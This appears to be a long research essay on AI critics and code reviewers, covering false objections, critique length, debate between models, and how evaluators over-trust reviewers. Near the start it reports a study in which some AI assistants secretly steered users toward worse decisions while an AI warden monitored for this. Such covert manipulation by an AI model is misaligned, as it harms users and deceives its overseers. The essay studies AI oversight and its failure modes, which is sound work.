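*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design. It tests an AI "warden" that reads a person's conversation with an assistant and privately warns them if the assistant seems to be manipulating them. The 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest. Each participant used four assistants, two of which secretly tried to steer them toward a worse choice, while the other two were honest. The study could therefore measure both whether warnings helped and how much harm false warnings did.

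The warden reduced manipulative assistants' success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. But people working with honest assistants also made the right choice less often, by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for example, the warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation.

If both kinds of mistake matter equally, these figures imply that the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of assistants are manipulative (8.6 ÷ 43.6). A trial that used only manipulative assistants would have shown a large benefit and no harm.

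Average accuracy can also hide both effects. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about unfamiliar technologies before and after hearing from an AI. When a single AI argued for one answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. People may have ignored the AI, or it may have helped as many as it misled. Comparing each person's answers before and after can distinguish these explanations. When two AIs argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, so evaluators may benefit from seeing a defence of the answer alongside the critique.

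### A trial that separates help from persuasion

A better trial of a critic would use flawed and sound versions of the same answers and control which critique each evaluator sees. The same objection can then be true of one version and false of the other, like the shared-list objection to `n_lists`. If evaluators read exactly the same critique of both versions, its style can't explain why they reject one more often than the other.

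The trial needs at least five conditions. Evaluators see flawed answers with no critique, a true critique or a false critique, and sound answers with no critique or a false critique. They decide whether to accept each answer and, if they reject it, say what is wrong. The percentages below are invented.

| Answer | Critique | Evaluators who reject the answer | Evaluators who name the real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
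| Flawed | None | 40% | 35% |
| Flawed | True | 85% | 80% |
| Flawed | False | 55% | 25% |
| Sound | None | 10% | – |
| Sound | False | 40% | – |

In this example, a true critique helps people greatly, reducing missed flaws from 60% to 15%. A false critique persuades people to condemn more sound answers, raising the share from 10% to 40%. The third row would be misleading in a trial that recorded only verdicts. People reject more flawed answers after reading a false critique, so their verdicts look more accurate, but the improvement is accidental. Fewer people find the real flaw, because the false objection has distracted some of them from it.

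Several details could spoil the results:

- The false critiques should be ones that the critic actually wrote and that experts then rejected. People may find invented ones easier to dismiss.
- No evaluator should see both versions of an answer, because comparing them would reveal the flaw.
- If evaluators give a verdict before reading the critique, those in the conditions without a critique should get a second look too. Some evaluators should see the critique from the start, since Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide first.
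- False critiques should be about as common as they will be in practice. If half the critiques are false, people may learn to distrust them all.
- A further condition should tell evaluators that the critic found nothing wrong. This may reassure them too much when the answer is flawed.

To predict the critic's overall effect, a developer also needs to know how often it produces each kind of critique. Suppose it names the real flaw in 60% of flawed answers, makes only a false objection to 10%, and finds nothing in the other 30%. It makes a false objection to 20% of sound answers. If people treat its silence the same as having no critique, they will reject

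0.6 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% + 0.3 × 40% = 68.5% of flawed answers

and

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16% of sound answers.

The next table applies these rates to 100 answers.

| Flawed answers in 100 | Critic | Flaws missed | Sound answers condemned | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 30.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 |
| 50 | Yes | 15.8 | 8.0 | 23.8 |
| 10 | No | 6.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| 10 | Yes | 3.2 | 14.4 | 17.6 |

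The critic seems clearly helpful when half the answers are flawed. But when only 10 answers in 100 are flawed, evaluators make more mistakes with the critic than without it. Even then, the critic could be worth using if a missed flaw does at least about twice as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer.

The harm from false critiques can be harder to detect than the benefit from true ones, because it may be a small effect spread over many sound answers. Suppose true critiques raise the rejection rate for flawed answers from 40% to 60%. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 95 independent judgments per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the rejection of sound answers, it needs about 680. But if 90 of every 100 answers are sound, and each of those comes with a false critique, the smaller rise means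 that people reject four or five more sound answers. A trial large enough to show that a critic helps may therefore be much too small to show that it does little harm.

The same design can test ways to make evaluators less gullible. Suppose they had a quick way to check objections, and so rejected 15% of the sound answers that received a false critique instead of 40%. With the same critic and 10 flawed answers in 100, they would reject 9.9 sound answers instead of 14.4. Total mistakes would fall to about 13, fewer than without the critic.

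## Choosing how many objections to show

A developer can show evaluators fewer objections instead of making them better at rejecting false ones. But a shorter critique also leaves out some real flaws, so someone has to decide where the critic should stop.

### Why longer critiques contain more of both

A critic usually has a few objections it can support well and many more that are doubtful. Suppose it lists five objections to a long program in order of confidence, with the chance that each is real shown below.

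| Objection | Chance that it is real | Real flaws named so far, on average | False objections so far, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30% | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 15% | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 5% | 2.00 | 3.00 |

As the list of objections grows, recall never falls, because adding an objection can't make the critic name fewer flaws, but precision falls from 90% to 40%. The first two objections account for three quarters of the real flaws and only a sixth of the false objections.

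Some measures also make long critiques look worse than they are. McAleese and colleagues asked raters whether a critique contained at least one invented problem. If each objection independently has a 10% chance of being invented, a critique with one objection has a 10% chance of containing an invented problem and a critique with five has a 41% chance, even though the individual objections are equally good.

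### Force Sampling Beam Search

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT tended to stop after a few objections. McAleese and colleagues wanted to control the length of its critiques without retraining it, so they developed a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on the format of the critiques, in which each objection starts with a passage quoted from the answer, called a highlight. The procedure works as follows:

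1. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to quote part of the answer and comment on it. It samples four versions.
2. The reward model, trained on people's ratings of critiques, scores each version. The program keeps the best two.
3. It removes the end of each surviving critique, including any closing paragraph without a highlight, and inserts the opening marker again. The critic now has to raise another objection. The program samples four continuations of each critique.
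4. It repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds. The first round yields 4 critiques and the other three yield 8 each, making 28.
5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The short critiques from early rounds are still candidates in the last step, so forcing the critic to continue doesn't guarantee a long result. The result depends on the length modifier, because an extra highlight is worth including only if it lowers the reward score by less than the modifier. The scores in this table are invented.

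| Critique | Reward score | Total, modifier 0 | Total, modifier 0.2 | Total, modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 highlight | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 3 highlights | 1.7 | 1.7 | **2.3** | 3.2 |
| 5 highlights | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | **3.4** |

McAleese and colleagues tried four modifiers, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used four highlights as the standard setting. As the modifier rose, critiques missed fewer serious problems but contained more nitpicks and invented problems. The search can only choose among critiques the model can write. When the researchers applied it to ChatGPT, the critiques also became more comprehensive, but no setting made them very precise.

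The search also inherits the reward model's mistakes. A false objection that raters found convincing may get a high score, and searching through 28 critiques is more likely to turn one up than drawing a single sample. The reward model still helped overall in these experiments, because the search produced longer critiques with fewer false or trivial objections than expected for their length.

People can also use the same scores to choose which answers to review. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly, reviewers were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones. The researchers did not know which critique length would be best for collecting training data, because they did not have the resources to train a generator for each setting.

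### Rejecting an answer if any check finds an error

Running a critic several times changes the same balance. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reject a proof if any of several checks reports an error. Kong and colleagues also used this rule, accepting a proof only if all eight runs of their critic accepted it.

Suppose a single run rejects 30% of flawed proofs and 3% of sound ones, and that the runs are independent.

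| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 3% |
| Five runs, reject if any reports an error | 83% | 14% |
| Five runs, reject if most report an error | 16% | under 0.1% |

Majority voting makes things worse here because the runs that miss a subtle error outvote the ones that find it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, majority voting made almost no difference. Real runs miss some of the same errors, so the gain from rejecting whenever any run reports an error is smaller than in the table.

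The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error it finds, so it needs at most seven checks. On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, this method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% (calculated from the published balanced score) to 82%. The share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

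Some of that fall came from mistakes in the grading. Huang and colleagues examined a sample of cases in which a model had rejected a supposedly sound proof:

| Model | Critical error that graders missed | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The samples are small, and the researchers were judging their own method. Still, the difference between the models is large. Rejecting on any reported error seems to do little harm with a strong critic, but with a weak one, most of the objections are false. An evaluator given every error reported in seven checks would also have a longer list to work through.

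### What an objection is worth

OpenAI's approach to this problem for its Codex code reviewer starts from the value of a single comment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give this formula:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Showing a correct objection can prevent the harm the flaw would have done, but the reader has to spend effort checking every objection, whether or not it is right. A false alarm can also do further harm, such as prompting an unnecessary change to the code. Even a correct objection can be worth less than the effort of checking it. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

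Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 answers, of which 10% are flawed. It names the flaw in 80% of the flawed answers and makes a false objection to 20% of the sound ones, with at most one objection per answer. That gives 80 real objections and 180 false ones, so only 80 of 260 are real. If a real objection saves 100 minutes, checking takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 20, the average value of an objection is

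(80 ÷ 260) × 100 − 10 − (180 ÷ 260) × 20 ≈ 7 minutes

If the generator improves until only 5% of its answers are flawed, the same critic becomes a burden.

| | 10% of answers flawed | 5% of answers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Real objections | 80 | 40 |
| False objections | 180 | 190 |
| Share of objections that are real | 31% | 17% |
| Average value of an objection | 7 minutes gained | 9 minutes lost |
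| Total for 1,000 answers | 30 hours gained | 35 hours lost |

With these costs, an objection is worth showing if its chance of being real is above 25%. In general, the break-even chance is

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

A developer should apply this test to each objection separately, because the average can be positive even when many objections aren't worth reading. Suppose the critic divides the 260 objections into a confident half, with 70 real ones, and a doubtful half, with 10. The confident half saves 75 hours and the doubtful half loses 45. Showing only the confident half more than doubles the time saved, but misses 10 flaws. If the critic sorts its objections equally well when only 5% of answers are flawed, the confident ones still save about 21 hours.

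The time at stake matters as much as the critic's accuracy. If a flaw would waste 1,000 minutes instead of 100, the break-even chance falls to about 3%, and most doubtful objections become worth checking, so a single setting can't suit both a payment system and a weekend project. The formula treats comments as independent, although the tenth comment on a page probably gets less attention than the first.

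In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) found a problem with telling the critic how bad each kind of mistake is and letting it decide. They asked four models to estimate the probability that a proposed software fix would fail its tests, and to accept or reject the fix. Half of the fixes failed. If accepting a bad fix is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the model should reject any fix with at least a 9% chance of failing.

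Rejecting every fix would have cost 1 unit per software issue. After reading about these costs, the models made decisions that cost more, at 1.4 to 3.7 units per issue. They usually followed the 9% rule but applied it to poor probability estimates. Mistral's model often reported exactly the threshold stated in the prompt. The cost fell to between 1.0 and 1.1 units when the researchers used code to apply the 9% rule to probabilities the models had given under equal costs.

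That improvement came from rejecting nearly everything, so the result isn't a useful strict reviewer. Much of the change in the probabilities also appeared when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Still, it seems safer to ask a critic how likely an objection is to be real, and to weigh the consequences of mistakes afterwards.

### The Codex reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues prioritized precision over recall because developers ignore or turn off a reviewer that wastes their time. Each team can adjust the reviewer's instructions to suit its own code, so that it reports only the most certain and critical problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between.

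Better information can improve both precision and recall. CriticGPT read a short piece of code without its surroundings, while the Codex reviewer can open other files in the same project and run code. For example, to check whether `n_lists` mishandles n = 0, it can call the function and drop the objection if the result is correct. In OpenAI's tests, when GPT-5 saw only the proposed change, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

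By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, submitted for review. The December 2025 report gives these figures:

- The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex.
- Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments.
- On pull requests written by people, they did so for 53% of comments.
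- Over 80% of the reactions that developers left on its comments were positive.

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use, testing it on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. With a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer still found a large share of the serious problems. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. When they reduced the computation, recall dropped faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people.

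This test can't measure the value of new objections, because it has no record of a problem that a reviewer with more time finds and nobody had identified before. In the results on Codex-written code, the same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code, so it might miss its own characteristic mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code, but their evidence is how often it raises problems that people act on.

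### Acted on does not mean correct

A developer may change code because a comment is right, because the change is harmless, or because making it is quicker than arguing. Even the false objection about n = 0 would count as a success if it led the developer to rewrite the code in a way that happened to fix the shared list.

Developers also ignore comments that are right. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said she had several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found only after an hour's investigation that it was correct. The experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to judge comments found it hard to assess code they didn't maintain.

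The resolution rates published for different products are not comparable. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI comments on open-source Python projects. Developers marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's. But 89% of Codex's resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot's resolved comments were more often about documentation or alternative approaches, so its higher rate may be partly because its suggestions were easier to accept.

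The "resolved" label is unreliable in both directions. Cynthia and colleagues read the replies to 470 unresolved comments and found that developers had accepted 114 of the comments without marking them as resolved and had rejected 67 as incorrect. In 112 cases, the code was intentional.

A flaw may also remain after a comment about it is marked resolved. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a reviewer who points out that a function accepts −3 when it should reject every quantity below 1. Reformatting the line makes the comment look outdated but doesn't change what the function does. A later version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Alenezi built revision histories with 441 such problems to test a rule that treats a changed line as a repair. The rule was wrong in 73% of the states where the problem remained.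 Because the histories were artificial, this figure doesn't measure how often the error happens in real projects.

To measure precision, a developer needs people to carefully judge a sample of comments, including those nobody acted on. Data on how often comments lead to code changes is easier to collect and still helps developers notice when a reviewer suddenly gets worse.

### Different settings for training and for people

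Trębacz and colleagues recommend separate critics for training a generator and for helping developers. A critic used in training can raise objections much more freely, because no person has to read them. If checking takes no time and a false alarm is only as bad as losing 2 minutes, the break-even chance in the earlier example falls from 25% to about 2%.

False alarms can do some harm in training. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard to satisfy a critic prone to false alarms may produce overly cautious code. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, the most aggressive critic led the generator to make correct answers wrong.

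A training-time checker can also have extra information about the task, including exactly what the code is supposed to do. A deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted, and a wrong inference leads to a false objection.

Written rules can supply some of the missing information. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a message that one program sends and another listens for. Renaming it looks like harmless tidying, and the code still compiles, but the second program stops receiving the message. A reviewer with a rule about such messages has good reason to object. In OpenAI's tests, reviewers with such rules found 98% of the violations they were supposed to report, while a reviewer without them found 58%. The comparison favors the rules because some violations were hard to recognise without them. Srikanth also found that broad rules easily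 created noise, so teams should keep rules short and limit each one to the code it concerns.

### The trade-off in 2026

Two versions of a benchmark from the same team differ on whether asking a reviewer to look again increases the proportion of its comments that are wrong or irrelevant. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a known defect. It compared reviewers that made a single pass with reviewers that repeatedly looked for bugs they had missed. The last two columns give the number of useful comments for every comment that was wrong or irrelevant.

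| Model | Defects found, single review | Defects found, repeated search | Useful per useless comment, single review | Useful per useless comment, repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 33% | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18% | 28% | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The smaller model made more useless comments than useful ones. Pereira and colleagues suspect it had trouble concluding that there was nothing more to find.

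In November, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reported that a second look increased both the share of defects found and the share of useful comments for all four models tested. The first paper describes a reviewer under explicit pressure to find missed bugs, while *CR-Bench-v2* describes one that criticises and revises its own review. This could explain the different results, because revision can remove bad comments as well as add new ones, but the team did not test this. The scores come from AI judges, which agreed on which reviewers were better but not on how good they were.

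A system that raises more objections isn't necessarily less precise. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviews of scientific papers, the most exhaustive AI reviewer found 64% of the known critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. About 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented. Another AI reviewer found fewer flaws, and 16.2% of those it reported were invented. Both invention rates are minimum estimates, because the model used to check the reviews tended to accept claimed flaws.

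Companies' AI code reviewers differ widely in how many comments they make. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports an average of 0.9 comments per pull request from Codex and 8.1 from Amazon Q when each reviewed code from its own company's agents. GitHub says in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that "silence is better than noise" and that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of reviews. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, its reviewer finds an average of 7.5 problems in changes of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may have left some false ones unmarked.

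### What a clean review is worth

A reviewer that makes few comments approves more code without any, and people may take that as a guarantee that the code has no flaws. In the example with 1,000 answers, the critic raises no objection to 740, of which 20 are flawed. The chance of a flaw is 2.7% among these answers, compared with 10% among all answers, so the lack of an objection is useful evidence.

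Silence from a reviewer with lower recall is much less reassuring. The best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* found only about a third of the known defects, though newer models may do better. If a critic objects to a third of flawed answers and a fifth of sound ones, a 10% chance of a flaw falls only to about 8.5% when the critic raises no objection. A critic's silence can be weak evidence even when most of its comments are useful. In the same benchmark, 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8% of the known defects.

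Trusting a reviewer too much can cancel its benefit. Suppose that people working alone find 40 of every 100 flaws, and that a reviewer points out 33 of the 100. If people confirm those 33 and read everything else as carefully as before, they find about 27 more and miss 40. If they stop reading code that the reviewer has passed, they miss 67, which is more than the 60 they would have missed without the reviewer.

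Trębacz reported that some people at OpenAI were starting to treat approval as a sign that code was safe to deploy. A team described in OpenAI's *harness engineering* went further and made human review optional. Its coding agent revises each change until all the AI reviewers approve it. Repeated revision removes flaws the reviewers can detect, but it could also turn a detectable flaw into one they miss.

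People seem to be reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, as in early 2024. But by June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to less than half the early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% of it on changes written with AI. The cause may be the growing volume of code rather than trust in AI reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a 2026 survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company by Newman, Bird and colleagues, found that using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

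OpenAI tracks how often merged code later needs a bug fix, and Trębacz and colleagues report that this has become less common. That measure misses flaws that nobody has noticed yet. A team can also have people fully review a random sample of the changes that the AI reviewer passed, without telling them that the AI had passed those changes.

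## Checking a critique before relying on it

Someone also has to check the objections a critic raises. A test that anyone can run gives the strongest evidence. A second model's opinion of the critique, a reply from the generator, and a vote among several critics usually give weaker evidence, in roughly descending order of strength, though this depends heavily on the models involved.

### Evidence that anyone can check

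An objection is easiest to check when it comes with its own proof. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call such a proof a witness. It certifies an error, and a checker can verify it by reading only a small part of the answer. Counterexamples, failing tests and contradictory statements can all be witnesses. They define a critique as a claim about an answer together with a witness. This definition is stricter than the usual one, since most of the critics described so far could object without proving anything.

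A verifier V, which may be a person or a model, checks a witness w against an answer a to a question q. It works within a budget B, such as half an hour:

Check_V(w; q, a, B) = upheld, rejected or unresolved

The critique is valid if the result is "upheld". This definition assumes that V never upholds a bad witness, which no real person or model can guarantee. "Unresolved" is useful in practice because evaluators who can't settle an objection in time don't have to accept or dismiss it.

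Running `n_lists` with n set to 0 shows that the critique claiming it returns `[[]]` is false. Appending 5 to one inner list confirms the true objection, because all the inner lists change.

The function still has the shared-list bug, so rejecting the false claim doesn't show that the function is correct. Marro and colleagues' judges had a separate verdict, "wrong problem", for a critique that objects to a flawed answer on mistaken grounds. This verdict counts as a rejection of the critique, so a critic gets no credit for being right by accident that the answer is flawed.

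Their critics could make three types of claim:

- Incorrectness: the answer contains a specific error.
- Ill-posedness: the question is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete in a way that changes the answer. Two incompatible readings would be a witness.
- Obscurity: the answer skips or fails to explain something, so nobody can check it within the budget. The witness identifies the gap.

The complaint that `n_lists` doesn't raise an error for negative n is a claim that the request is ill-posed, because it doesn't specify what should happen in that case. Letting critics also claim that an answer is obscure stops a generator from avoiding criticism by writing answers that nobody can follow.

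In the experiment, eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answered each other's. The model that wrote a question also reviewed the answers. It accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. A panel of other models unanimously upheld 566 objections and rejected 10, and people decided another 44. (The published counts add up to 620.)

The panel upheld over 90% of the critiques, but this isn't the critics' precision. A critique counted as upheld if it identified at least one real error, even if its other claims were false. Many of the answers also came from weak models, which gave critics plenty of real errors to find.

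Marro and colleagues report that the rankings of the models hardly changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 replaced people as the final judges. But people had decided only 61 claims, so replacing them couldn't have changed much. In one published example, the generator admitted that it had confused two mathematical norms, and GPT-3.5 ruled in its favour because of how well it acknowledged the error.

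Checking a narrow claim can still take a long time. People with master's degrees or doctorates, who could use any tools they liked, spent about 90 hours, including preliminary work, judging 186 claims, or roughly half an hour per claim.

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. In 160 of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. Answers from the strongest models rarely contradicted each other (at most 0.4% of pairs), but they could still be wrong, because two models that make the same mistake don't contradict each other.

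A failing test proves a flaw only if the test is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI models review BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, and the models flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. For January 1 to 10, that means ten dates, but the test required nine. A critic could therefore truthfully report that a correct program failed the test. Agarwal describes a test that seemed to confirm a leak in an encryption library but was detecting the test's own computation.

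A good safeguard is to run the test on a version known to be correct. The shared-list test passes on `[[] for _ in range(n)]` and fails on `[[]] * n`, so it detects the bug. The checker should also compare the test with the original request, in case the test and the "correct" version are based on the same misunderstanding.

### A critique of the critique

If an objection has no witness, a second model can review it, much as Saunders and colleagues' model and DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier judged critiques. Confirming an objection should again be easier than finding a flaw. Reviewing the n = 0 claim, for example, only requires knowing what Python does when it multiplies a list by zero.

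Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. Participants took turns at different levels. At the first level, they answered exam questions themselves. At the second, they saw two earlier answers to a question, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the third, they saw the original answers and two critiques of them, criticised the critiques and gave their own answer. The table shows how often people at each level were right. The last column shows the result of a vote among several critiques, which takes about as much total effort as a critique of critiques.

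| Exam | Answering | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual patterns | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but so did the amount of work. Compared with a vote that took similar effort, a critique of critiques gained between 0 and 4 percentage points. Each exam had 64 questions, so the largest gain was fewer than three questions. The participants were also solving the problem again with earlier attempts in front of them, which is different from deciding whether a particular objection is true.

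Models did worse in the same study. When Qwen2.5 14B reviewed one right and one wrong input, it gave the right answer 52% to 56% of the time, depending on the level. When both inputs were wrong, it recovered in under 2% of cases. It apparently chose between the answers it was given and rarely worked out a new one. Qwen2.5 14B is small and old, and a current model would probably do much better. But a reviewer that depends this heavily on its input can't catch a false objection if the other critique it receives makes the same mistake.

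It is therefore better to ask the second model for a concrete example that can be checked than for an opinion. An evaluator can test a claim like "`n_lists(0)` returns `[]`" by running the code, but has little to go on if the response is only "The objection seems wrong".

### A reply from the generator

A generator can also defend its answer while a judge decides who is right. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with it. Neither had to argue for a position it didn't hold. After two rounds of simultaneous speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

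The researchers compared this debate with a format they call consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. They also tested shorter versions in which the judge saw only the answer, or only the answer and the critic's opening statement.

The table compares debate with consultancy. The judge's score (macro-F1) combines how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. The percentages are shares of all answers.

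| Debater / judge | Task | Change in judge's score | Wrong answers judge approved, consultancy → debate | Wrong answers critic approved | Right answers critic rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 20.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
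| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 13.0% | 10.7% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs, mainly by making judges approve fewer wrong answers. The third pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and to 3.3 points with a stronger judge and the original prompt, because both changes improved the judge's performance without a critic.

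All five critics approved wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. An evaluator mostly needs to know what share of a critic's objections are invented, which can be high even when invented objections look rare in the table. The weakest critic objected to about 33% of all answers, and a third of those answers were right. Of the answers Gemini's critic objected to, under 3% were right. These counts also leave out false objections to answers that were wrong for some other reason, like the n = 0 claim.

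Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate. With a critic present, it mostly summarised the arguments. Claude Opus labelled the judge's behaviour by reading the transcripts, and nobody compared its labels with a person's. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

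The replies made almost no difference. For the three pairs that benefited, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the whole debate or only the critic's opening statement. In one exchange, a critic claimed that a correct program would print −1 when it should print 3. The critic had skipped a line that updated a counter, and it repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out.

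Another exchange also involved the input n = 0, for which the program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic identified the problem but misstated the printed number. The judge rejected the objection on the grounds that the program had a special case for n = 0, but the code had no such line. Running the program once with that input would have shown that the output was wrong.

A debate about the false critique of `n_lists` could go wrong in a similar way. The generator would correctly reply that multiplying a list by zero gives an empty list. A judge that can't run the code has only two conflicting claims to compare. Even if the judge accepts the generator's reply, it may approve the function because the only objection has failed.

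### Accepting the answer's framing

Judges and critics often checked an answer against the explanation given for it instead of the original problem. Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance. In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the output consisted of the input grid and its reflections, arranged in four quarters. The judge in the consultancy format compared the answer with this description row by row, found that it matched, and approved it. But the third example in the puzzle contradicted the description, and 165 cells of the answer were wrong.

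This pattern appeared in 89% to 100% of judges' wrong approvals on the puzzles, and in 85% to 100% of critics' wrong approvals across both kinds of task. On code, weaker judges more often just repeated the proposer's claims. In 35% to 70% of wrong approvals on code, the judge had worked through only test cases already in the transcript.

Frame inheritance would hide the bug in `n_lists` too. If the generator explains that its function "returns n empty lists", a checker may print `n_lists(3)`, count three empty lists and approve it. To find the bug, the checker has to go back to the request and consider what someone would do with the lists.

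Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to compare the proposer's framing with the critic's and name the check that would best distinguish them, but they haven't tested this. A simpler precaution is to have the critic read the request and write some tests before it sees the generator's explanation.

### Agreement among several critics

Agreement among reviewers can be weak evidence that a critique is correct. In Agarwal's study, ten reviewers confirmed a false OpenSSL vulnerability, even though the search had used more than 80 agents, including some assigned to refute proposed defects.

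The agents wrongly reasoned that if an attacker's altered copy of an encrypted message happened to have valid padding (standard filler), the software would recover the real key and react differently. Only the original message produces the real key. An altered message with valid padding produces a wrong key, which fails a later check, and from outside this looks the same as invalid padding. A test with only three cases refuted the claim. Both cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so the attacker would learn nothing.

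Voting removes errors that reviewers make independently, but not errors they share. Suppose half of all objections are false, and each reviewer upholds 95% of true objections and 20% of false ones. If one reviewer upholds an objection, there is an 83% chance that it is true. If the reviewers' errors were independent, support from a majority of eleven would raise this to about 99%. But if 5% of false objections rest on a misconception that every reviewer shares, those will pass any vote, so even with a thousand reviewers, the chance that an upheld objection is true can't rise above about 95%.

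Similar models probably share many misconceptions because they learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If several models have only roughly learned that multiplying a list repeats its contents, they may all wrongly accept that `[[]] * 0` still contains one empty list.

Unanimous rejection can be wrong for the same reason. Agarwal's reviewers dismissed a real vulnerability because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file, which they considered impractical. Another agent, told to look for a smaller trigger, found one of 4.8 KB. It succeeded because it had a different task, and another reviewer would probably have rejected the vulnerability too.

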